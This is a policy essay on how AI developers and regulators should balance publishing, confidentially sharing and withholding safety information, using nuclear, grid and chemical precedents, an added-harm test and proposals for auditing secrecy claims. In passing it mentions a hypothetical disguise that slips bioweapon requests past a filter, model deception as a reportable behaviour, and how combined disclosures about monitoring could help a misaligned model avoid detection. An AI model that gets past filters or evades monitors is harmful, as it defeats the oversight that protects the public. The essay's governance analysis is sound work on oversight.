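No regime requires anyone to publish a working method of attack. The NRC withholds guard positions, FERC withholds details of weaknesses in the grid, and no AI law requires a developer to explain how to get past its filters. Even the campaigners who sued these agencies mostly wanted other information, such as the name of a utility that had broken the rules or the text of a testing framework.

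Most regimes also publish their rules and at least some outcomes. Anyone can find out that a reactor shut down unexpectedly, and chemical companies can't claim secrecy for the findings of a health and safety study. The US testing framework is the main exception for rules, and the AI laws are the exception for outcomes because none of them makes incident reports public.

Regulators differ on whether to name companies that break the rules. The NRC names the plant but keeps the weakness secret, while the grid regulators now keep both the company's name and the weakness secret. The NRC's approach suits AI better, because there are so few frontier developers that withholding a name would conceal little.

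The cases also differ in how much the public learns about security performance. The public gets a rough grade for security findings at reactors, but nothing similar for electricity companies. AI developers have to describe how they protect their unreleased weights, but not how well the protection works.

The older regimes offer almost no guidance on internal use, because nobody can run a nuclear plant unnoticed. The three states receive regular confidential summaries, while the EU receives a report only when a developer puts a model on the EU market.

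### The added-harm test

The points of agreement fit a simple test, although no law states it in quite this form. A developer or an authority should publish a piece of information if its value to the public exceeds the added harm. The added harm is the increase in the chance of misuse, given what attackers already know, multiplied by what the misuse would cost:

added harm = (chance of misuse if published − chance if not published) × cost of misuse

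The public value is an increase too. It is whatever the public gains beyond the benefit of telling only a regulator.

US officials adopted a similar test for maps after some agencies had taken data offline without assessing the risk. Under the Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005), an agency should restrict data only if it would help someone choose or attack a target, attackers couldn't easily get the same information elsewhere, and the security risk of releasing it outweighs the benefit to society. The National Academies' *Geospatial Data Governance Policies and Procedures* (2025) still offers airports this procedure as a model.

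Asking whether information is available elsewhere can rule out most restrictions. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) examined 629 federal datasets that seemed likely to describe critical sites. Fewer than 6% looked useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1% were both useful and hard to replace. The full study, published by RAND, gives the example of Houchin, an oil platform off California. A federal website showed its location, but so did the nautical charts that ships need to avoid it, and an episode of *The X-Files* set on the platform showed its interior. The percentages don't carry over to AI, though, because a developer may be the only source of information about its own safeguards.

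The test covers misuse, but developers also worry about competitors. In 2024, in connection with a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to be transparent except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Belfield (2025) notes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that companies must therefore weigh commercial sensitivity against the public benefit. California's law is less demanding because it lets a developer redact a trade secret however much the public would gain from reading it.

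### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer discovers that a certain disguise gets some requests about biological weapons past its filter. It could publish only the finding that the filter has a gap, or it could publish the disguise as well. All the numbers here are invented:

- Successful misuse would cost $10 billion.
- Publishing the finding would raise the chance of misuse by 1 in a million, so the added harm is $10,000.
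- Publishing the disguise would raise the chance by a further 2 in 10,000, for another $2 million of added harm.
- The finding is worth $500,000 to the public, because customers and legislators can press for a fix. The disguise is worth only another $100,000, because few readers could do anything useful with it.

The developer should publish the finding and give the disguise to the regulator. But if someone had already posted the disguise on a popular forum, publishing it too might raise the chance of misuse by only 5 in a million. The added expected harm would then be $50,000, less than the benefit, so the developer should publish both.

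How much harm publication adds depends partly on whether attackers could discover the information themselves, whether they could use it, and whether defenders could use it to fix the problem. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) identifies these factors and argues that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. AI has probably enlarged this group by helping people apply research they couldn't have used alone, though it also makes independent discovery easier. If a good fix exists, publication can even reduce misuse.

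Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common excuse for publishing, that another team will soon publish the same thing anyway. They want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to decide.

### Weaknesses of the test

Nobody knows the real probabilities. In the example, the developer should publish the disguise if doing so raises the chance of misuse by 1 in 200,000 but not by 2 in 10,000, and no developer could reliably tell these apart. EPA and the Justice Department had the same difficulty in 2000, when they couldn't put the risks of chemical accidents and attacks on a common scale. The test is better for ranking risks than for measuring them. Under almost any plausible numbers, the disguise is more dangerous than the finding, and that is often enough to decide which passage to remove.

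Pieces of information that are harmless separately can also reveal something dangerous when combined. RAND left this problem out of its study. The Federal Geographic Data Committee called combined data a special challenge, but mainly advised people who combine sensitive datasets to consult whoever produced them. An AI developer might disclose in separate documents what share of internal sessions its monitors check, which behaviour they flag, and how long staff take to respond to an alert. Each fact is reassuring by itself, but together they could help a misaligned model or a dishonest employee work out which actions would go unnoticed.

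Combining facts can also help oversight. Belfield points out that a training run's length, computing power, dataset size and expected model abilities should roughly fit together, so a government that has all four can spot one that looks wrong. A competitor with the same facts could estimate how good the model will be.

Developers should therefore assess each new disclosure alongside everything they and others have already published. But this reasoning is easy to abuse, since almost any fact could be dangerous in combination with some others. A developer that withholds a fact on these grounds ought to tell the regulator which other facts it has in mind and what they would reveal together.

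The person making the estimate may also be biased. The Federal Geographic Data Committee warned that security advisers may overestimate the risk and overlook other sources of the same information. Publishers can easily underestimate the benefits, because these go to many users they may never meet. AI developers may exaggerate the danger of revealing an embarrassing weakness and play down the danger of advertising an impressive ability, even though criminals can learn which model to look for from a boast about its hacking skill.

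Writing the estimate down would make bias easier to spot. Navaie proposes that anyone who withholds safety research record who could misuse it, how, and on what scale. They would also record how likely and how harmful the misuse would be, whether redacting parts of the research would be enough, and when they will reconsider the decision. A public log would show what kind of material they had withheld.

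### Between publishing and withholding

A developer can often publish a summary of a sensitive passage, but readers can't see what the summary leaves out. The blog post *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* suggests that companies clearly flag any redaction that hides something important about the level of risk. The same rule would work for summaries.

A range is sometimes as useful as an exact figure. Legislators may want to know whether human experts review 10% or 90% of the changes to a training pipeline, but few would care about the precise percentage. The wording of a range still matters, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's "less than two" showed.

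Delaying publication works well for software flaws. A researcher who finds one usually tells the software's maker privately, then publishes after the maker has had time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using a master key.

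OpenAI borrowed the idea in 2019, when it delayed releasing the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2. Two master's students built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile.

For AI, delayed publication seems to suit a gap in a filter that a developer runs on its own servers, because the developer can update the filter for everyone at once. It works less well for models that people have downloaded, since the developer can't recall the copies. Some weaknesses also have no complete fix, so a promise to publish "once fixed" could mean never publishing. Navaie's version partly solves this by requiring researchers to announce immediately that they are withholding something and why. Delay is easier to apply to commercial secrets, since many lose their value with time. For example, a release date is less useful to rivals once the model is on sale.

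Supervised reading lets people examine a document without taking a copy. It suits professionals such as the auditors in Illinois, who will have the time and know what to look for. It has done little for the public, judging by the chemical reading rooms' twelve visitors a year.

### Two proposals for AI

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early scheme for sorting AI information, in which the public would receive nothing directly. Developers would tell only the government about their training methods, data, computing power and upcoming training runs. They would report risks, harms and safeguards to the government, other developers and independent experts. Developers would receive these reports only if they contributed their own, which gives them a reason to join. Reports to other developers and experts could leave out the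 company's name, but a government body able to keep the reports secure would see it.

Kolt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap, which can produce odd results. In their biology example, only the government would see how well a model designs experiments, while the government, rivals and outside experts would all see whether it can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen. The more dangerous result would have the wider audience. That may be right, since those readers can help reduce the danger, but all of them would have to keep the result secret. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that confusing different channels for risk information can produce systems that are hard to enforce or that discourage cooperation on safety. This is a reasonable concern about sending similar reports to regulators and rivals.

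Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on internal use, cover any model that does work shaping the company's own research or infrastructure, even if customers can use the model too. This is a condensed version of their table, with their advice on handling the risks:

| Category | What developers would disclose | Main worry | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where their abilities differ; scores on a few tests of AI research skill; these models' share of the computing power used to run models internally | Reveals strategy; could intensify a race | Publish the relationship after a short delay; summarise the computing figures |
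| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models run without human steering; share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Reveals ways of working; attracts criticism | Publish a general account; give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards; how the developer has tried to defeat them; scores on tests of misalignment and of how easy the model is to monitor | Exposes weaknesses | Publish a general or redacted account; send details securely |
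| Governance | Banned uses; rules for staff; worrying behaviour the developer watches for and its planned responses; how it reviews its practices; who has access | Embarrassment; discourages self-examination | Publish a summary; keep some outside reviews confidential |

Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four of these: the behaviour that developers monitor and how they plan to respond, the broad differences in ability between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of pipeline changes that a human expert reviews. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. These priorities seem sensible, because a developer could cover all four in a page or two without helping an attacker much. The test scores may be less useful, since Charnock and colleagues concede that the best models may be near the top score on the suggested tests.

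The paper leaves to future work the question of which items should be public and which only regulators should see. Until then, it expects developers to decide.

### Arguments for more publicity and more confidentiality

The best argument for publishing more is that nobody can predict who will notice a mistake. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analysis of the biology tests that OpenAI published for its o1-preview model. The analyst couldn't tell from the tests whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and wasn't sure OpenAI could either. Secrecy can also hide the fact that too much is being kept secret, as it did at Erwin.

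The best argument for confidentiality is that publication is irreversible. An authority that keeps an attack method secret can release it next year, but nobody can remove it from the internet once it has spread. Even a small chance that the method would help someone start a pandemic could outweigh a lot of useful scrutiny. Confidentiality can also get more evidence to people with the power to act on it. The EU's AI Office, for example, receives random samples of model outputs.

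These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because irreversibility is mainly a reason to withhold methods, while public scrutiny mostly depends on findings. Secrecy can also do irreversible harm if people at risk lose the chance to act in time. The arguments do conflict when the finding itself is sensitive.

### Eleven kinds of AI information

The placements below apply the added-harm test to what AI developers know. They are judgements, and reasonable people could disagree about several of them.

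| Information | Public | Confidential to government | Withheld | Contested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Nearly the full text | Security details | Nothing | No |
| Biological test results | Conclusion, type of test, score or range | Questions, transcripts and any dangerous steps the model got right | Nothing | No |
| Signs of deception | What the model did, how often, and whether it was in a test | Full transcripts; how the developer detected it | Nothing | No |
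| Safeguard weaknesses | That a gap exists, how serious it is and how long it has lasted | How to exploit it | Nothing | **Yes**, if there is no fix |
| Weight security | Whether it meets a stated standard | Security level and test results | Passwords and network plans, which inspectors can check on site | **Yes** |
| Incidents | Company, date, type and severity | Detailed causes | Nothing | **Yes** |
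| Work done by internal models | Kinds of task, time without supervision, share of changes that experts review | Which systems the models can alter | Details that don't affect risk | No |
| Computing power used internally | A broad range, some months late | Current figures | Nothing | **Yes** |
| An unreleased model much stronger than the public ones | That it exists and where it is stronger | Test results and uses | Details that don't affect risk | **Yes** |
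| Training methods | General approach to shaping behaviour | Changes that affect risk | The full recipe | No |
| Model weights | Nothing | Supervised access for testing | The weights themselves | No |

Biological test results would also be contested if anyone could download the model, because a terrorist could use a high score to choose which model to download.

Attackers who learn that a safeguard has a gap, even without details, know that it is worth searching for. This hardly matters once the developer has closed the gap. If the developer can't close it, the danger lasts for as long as people use the model, but throughout that time the public also needs to know that the safeguard is unreliable. Attackers probably assume that every filter has gaps, so publishing the general finding still seems right.

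For weight security, Belfield suggests that companies state publicly whether their security is good enough to meet their safety commitments. The government would get the details, including the company's position on a five-level scale developed at RAND. Companies have occasionally published their level. Publishing levels lets customers and legislators compare companies, but it may also show a thief which one is weakest. A public pass or fail avoids that problem, but it means little if the company both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. The NRC's security grades are more credible because its own inspectors assign them.

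Publishing anything about individual incidents would go further than any of the AI laws. But an incident's date, type and severity would rarely help an attacker, especially after the developer has contained it. The NRC publishes far more about reactors. The detailed account of the causes can stay confidential so that companies report candidly. Companies will object most to being named, but readers could often guess which company was involved.

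Computing power is contested for a different reason. Charnock and colleagues worry that if one developer publicly shifted computing power to internal use, competitors would feel compelled to speed up their own AI research. The added-harm test misses this risk because it involves no attacker. The figure for internal use is still valuable, because it is one of the few signs outsiders have of how quickly AI is taking over AI research. Publishing it as a range, some months late, would weaken the signal to competitors, but they would still notice a jump from one range to the next.

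The existence of a much stronger unreleased model is the hardest item to place in a tier. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that developers should provide assurance about non-public models too, while accepting that transparency can conflict with other goals. Early warning would also give testers, cybersecurity agencies and schools time to prepare, which is one of Belfield's reasons for wanting disclosure before training starts. But spies would learn from an announcement that there is something new to steal, and rivals would learn that they may be behind. Spies probably watch the leading developers anyway, so the effect on rivals may be the bigger problem. Anthropic has published an assessment of its Model 2, so at least one company has decided that it can accept these risks.

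It is also unclear when a duty to disclose such a model should begin, because developers improve their models continuously and "much stronger" doesn't set a precise threshold. One workable trigger would be when staff start using the model widely for the company's own research. From then on, its flaws could affect later models, even if the company never sells it.

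## Who should check secrecy claims about AI

Sorting information into tiers does little good if a developer can put something in the wrong tier without anyone noticing. Nearly every regime has some check against this, but several rarely operate.

| Regime | Who marks it secret | Who must justify that | Who else reads the full text | When secrecy ends | Cost of claiming too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
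| Freedom of information | Agencies, often at a company's request | The agency, in court | Sometimes a judge | No fixed date | The agency may pay the requester's legal fees |
| Nuclear plants | The NRC; companies, for business secrets | The company, for business secrets; otherwise the NRC, if sued | Committees of Congress | No fixed date | The NRC can refuse a company's claim |
| Power grid | FERC, or a company until FERC rules | FERC, if challenged | Congress; a judge, if someone sues | Five years on paper | Nothing |
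| Chemical companies' secrets | The company | The company, for most claims | EPA | Ten years for most claims, renewable | EPA can reject the claim |
| Classified information | Authorised officials | The official, if challenged | The appeals panel, if someone appeals | Usually 10 to 25 years | Discipline in theory, almost nothing in practice |
| California and New York | The developer | Unclear until a case reaches court | Nobody, unless the state investigates | No date | Up to $1 million; in New York, $3 million for later violations |
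| Illinois | The developer | Unclear until a case reaches court | From 2028, an auditor the developer hires | No date | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union | The company, in its public summary | The company, if the Commission asks in formal proceedings | The AI Office | No date | The Commission may treat the information as not confidential |
| US testing framework | Officials | The government, in court | Invited companies; perhaps a judge | Unknown | The government may pay legal fees |
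| Company risk reports | The developer | Nobody | A reviewer the developer chooses | No date | Public criticism |

### Which checks have changed behaviour

Outside reviewers often overturn secrecy claims. The classification appeals panel has released at least part of most documents it has considered, and the EPA has rejected chemical companies' claims, in whole or in part, in 39% of its decisions. But organizations that lose one claim can keep making similar ones, as the CIA and the Pentagon seem to have done.

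Requiring people to act to keep a secret seems to work better. When the classification order required agencies to re-examine their guides, they cancelled or merged nearly a third of them. Chemical companies withdrew all their claims in 573 cases.

Publicity can work faster than either. The NRC dropped its secrecy policy for two fuel factories less than four months after a television station reported the Erwin spill. Publicity can also lead to more secrecy. When people asked for the names of fined utilities, they lost access to the rest of the penalty notices too.

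Checks that rely on someone choosing to challenge a secrecy claim do the least. Only one insider's appeal reached the classification panel in fiscal year 2024. No one knows whether penalties work, because authorities almost never punish anyone for claiming too much secrecy. For AI, this favours checks that happen automatically, since people who can't see a redacted passage have little basis for a complaint.

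### When overclaiming pays

A company that cares only about money will overclaim unless:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain

The penalty is everything the company loses when it is caught, including the value of the secret. The gains and probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody knows what hiding a bad test result is worth.

Suppose officials review a quarter of claims, as the EPA must for many chemical claims, and recognise every bad claim they review. If hiding a test result is worth $2 million to a developer, the total penalty must exceed $8 million to deter a bad claim. The developer loses $2 million of that when the secret is disclosed, so the fine must exceed $6 million. If officials recognise only half the bad claims they review, the chance of being caught falls to one in eight and the fine must exceed $14 million.

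Without a fine, the company loses only the secret, and only a quarter of the time, so its expected profit from overclaiming is $1.5 million. Slow reviews raise that profit further.

California caps fines at $1 million per violation and does not routinely review redactions. If a developer has a 1 in 50 chance of being caught, even the maximum fine deters only violations that would gain it less than about $20,000. The law applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) penalises failure to publish "a compliant document", which suggests one violation per document, though the attorney general might try to count each bad redaction separately.

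Raising the chance of detection would help more than raising the cap on fines. A $3 million fine at the same odds of detection would deter gains up to about $61,000. Keeping the $1 million fine but catching half of all bad redactions would deter gains up to $1 million. An Illinois auditor who took redactions seriously might catch that share.

This model leaves out reputation, which may matter more to a developer than a fine. In the model, people also overclaim deliberately, but many unnecessary redactions probably come from cautious lawyers, who get blamed for leaks but not for redacting too much. A reviewer who regularly asks them for reasons may change their habits without fining anyone.

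### Reasons, samples and expiry dates

The least burdensome addition to the state laws would be to require developers to give the regulator a confidential reason for each redaction. The reason could be more specific than the public description that developers already have to give, and could state the legal ground and the harm the developer expects from publication. If each reason took two hours to write, one lawyer could explain a hundred redactions in about five weeks. Detailed reasons would also be useful to a thief, so the most sensitive ones could stay at the developer's office for officials to inspect.

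The regulator could then read a random sample of the redacted passages. Suppose a report has 40 redactions, four of them unjustified, and the regulator picks ten. The chance of missing all four is:

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 30%

So the regulator would find at least one bad redaction about 70% of the time, if it can recognise one. If there were only one, it would find it 25% of the time. Sampling is therefore better at catching developers who overclaim habitually than those who do it once, and finding one bad redaction could trigger a full review.

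The main cost of checking secrecy claims is hiring people who can tell whether a developer is protecting a valuable training method or hiding an embarrassing number. Illinois already has a way to pay them, because its General Assembly made large developers share the cost of administering its Act.

Expiry dates would force developers to reconsider old redactions. Two years might be enough for most commercial secrets, given how quickly developers replace their models. The drawbacks are paperwork and the risk that a developer loses a valuable secret by missing a deadline. A missed deadline shouldn't make a method of misuse public, so for those redactions the date should trigger a review instead of automatic release. An event such as the developer fixing the weakness could also trigger a review.

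### Appeals panels and judges

An appeals panel would let journalists and researchers challenge a redaction without going to court. The classification panel's majority voting is worth copying because it stops any single agency from protecting its own secrets. But that panel has a backlog of more than a thousand appeals, and an AI panel would need to decide within weeks. It would also have trouble finding members, since many people who can judge the value of a training method work or have worked for a developer. If the panel missed its deadline, commercial redactions could lapse while safety redactions stayed in place.

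A judge who reads the disputed material in private, as in challenges to FERC's designations, is more independent and adds only one or two readers. But only the attorney general can sue under the California and Illinois laws, so a journalist can't ask a judge to review a redaction. Legislators could allow such lawsuits after an appeal to the panel. The lawsuits would bring delay, legal fees and some nuisance claims from rivals, and judges might need a technical expert to explain the material.

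### Auditors the developer doesn't choose

Developers choose both METR and the Illinois auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more independent system, in which auditors would examine a company's non-public information and publish their conclusions. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. At the first, roughly the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, because the top two aren't yet feasible. Until they are, an auditor can judge the redactions it sees but can't be sure the company hasn't hidden something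 else.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion. This puts the burden of proof on the company without needing a fine. The proposal also includes a body to oversee the auditors and revoke their accreditation if necessary, modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal.

Payment is harder to fix. Even if an auditor's fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may hope the developer will hire it again. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these, because there is little evidence about how well they work. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Auditors would find it hard to stay under that limit with so few frontier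 developers. Staffing is also a constraint. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing frontier AI safety. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do such assessments, so they have an interest in creating demand for audits.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law in June that would have an outside evaluator read the unredacted risk report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The proposal also includes a useful test for redactions: someone who reads only the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the overall risk to someone who reads the full report.

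Anthropic proposes fines that grow with a company's global revenue, but it doesn't list unnecessary redactions among the violations. If it did, a fine of 1% would be $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. At a 1 in 50 chance of being caught, that fine would deter unnecessary redactions that gain the company up to about $4 million, compared with $20,000 in California.

Using government reviewers would also prevent developers from choosing their own reviewers. In comments on another proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors. The agency would still need enough staff to keep up with every release.

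Reviewers could do as METR did in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and try to flag each conclusion that relies on non-public evidence. Readers would then know which conclusions they can check themselves.

### Evaluators inside companies

An auditor who visits once a year may not know what to ask for. In their September paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend evaluators who stay continuously, much as the NRC stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant. The evaluators could ask for further information, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing. The evaluators would take serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to the government. When METR's tester worked inside Anthropic in March, the company fixed one gap in its monitoring within a day of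 hearing about it.

Placing evaluators in a company's offices takes staff time on both sides and puts trade secrets at greater risk, because the evaluators see things unrelated to their task. They may also become too friendly with the company's staff. Rotating evaluators reduces that danger, but each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

Amodei (2026) wants Congress to require such evaluators. The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. The speed limits would depend on embedded evaluators or people in a similar role, because outsiders can't otherwise tell how a company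 uses an unreleased model.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's September essay by asking whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This lead is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but a weaker objection to the evaluators, who would read Anthropic's secrets along with everyone else's.

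Congress may soon be more receptive. AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The White House could still resist a bill.

### Employees and legislators

Some employees already have access to both the public and private versions of a report and can compare them. SB 53 gives whistleblowers strong protection. Once an employee shows that reporting a violation contributed to their dismissal, the developer must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But this protection covers only certain safety staff, which may leave out the lawyers and communications staff who decide what to redact.

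Legislators could extend the protection to anyone who has seen the full text, including contractors. This would cost the state little, but an employee with a grudge could expose real secrets. Protecting only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and officially appointed evaluators would reduce that risk. Company lawyers would need separate rules because of their duties to their client.

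Legislators could also give themselves access. Congress already has access to protected nuclear and grid information, whereas Anthropic could refuse to give METR's full study to Liam Byrne's committee in Britain. A law could let a small committee read such documents in a secure room without taking copies. But politicians may gain more from a leak than other readers do, and members of Congress can't be prosecuted for what they reveal in a floor speech. Legislators would also need expert staff to understand much of what they read.

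### How much more readers add to the risk of leaks

Each of these checks except an expiry date lets more people read the secret, which makes a leak more likely. The risk grows proportionally more when few people already know the secret. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a year. If 500 employees know it, adding 20 outsiders raises the yearly chance of a leak from about 4.9% to 5.1%. If only ten employees know it, the same 20 outsiders triple the chance, from 0.1% to 0.3%.

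The objection is therefore weak for test results that much of the company has seen, and strong for a method of bypassing a filter when only a few engineers know the method. It is also stronger when outsiders keep copies on their own computers. Charnock and colleagues suggest making evaluators use the developer's devices, logging what they open, and limiting what they take away. These controls would also work for regulators and legislators, but a developer shouldn't control reviewers' notes so tightly that they can't write an honest report.

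### When officials and companies both want secrecy

EPA is willing to reject a chemical company's secrecy claim because the agency has no stake in keeping the information secret. If officials and a company both want the same information kept secret, the officials have no reason to reject the claim and the company has no reason to complain. That seems to have happened with the names of fined utilities, and it may be happening with the federal testing framework.

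Government officials have plenty of reasons to agree to AI developers' secrecy claims. They may want to use a model's hacking skills without revealing to other countries how good those skills are. If they approved a model that later caused an accident, they may be as embarrassed as its developer. SB 53's exception for federal contracts may also give them a legal way to agree to secrecy.

Because the officials who impose fines would be keeping the secret too, a larger fine wouldn't help. The check has to come from someone neither they nor the company controls, such as a judge or a legislative committee, or from a duty to report that officials can't waive, like the one that exposed the Erwin spill. AI laws could similarly require a yearly public count of incidents, rejected redactions, and documents withheld under government contracts, with the figures confirmed by an auditor outside the agency.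 Spies would learn a little from the count, and in a year with only one incident, people might guess which company had it.

This case also weakens the argument for relying only on government reviewers, who are independent of the developer but not of other officials. A private evaluator with a right to publish could at least announce that something was missing. But if the agency controlled the evaluator's funding and assignments, it could punish an embarrassing report by giving the next job to someone else. Giving that control to an independent board would be safer.
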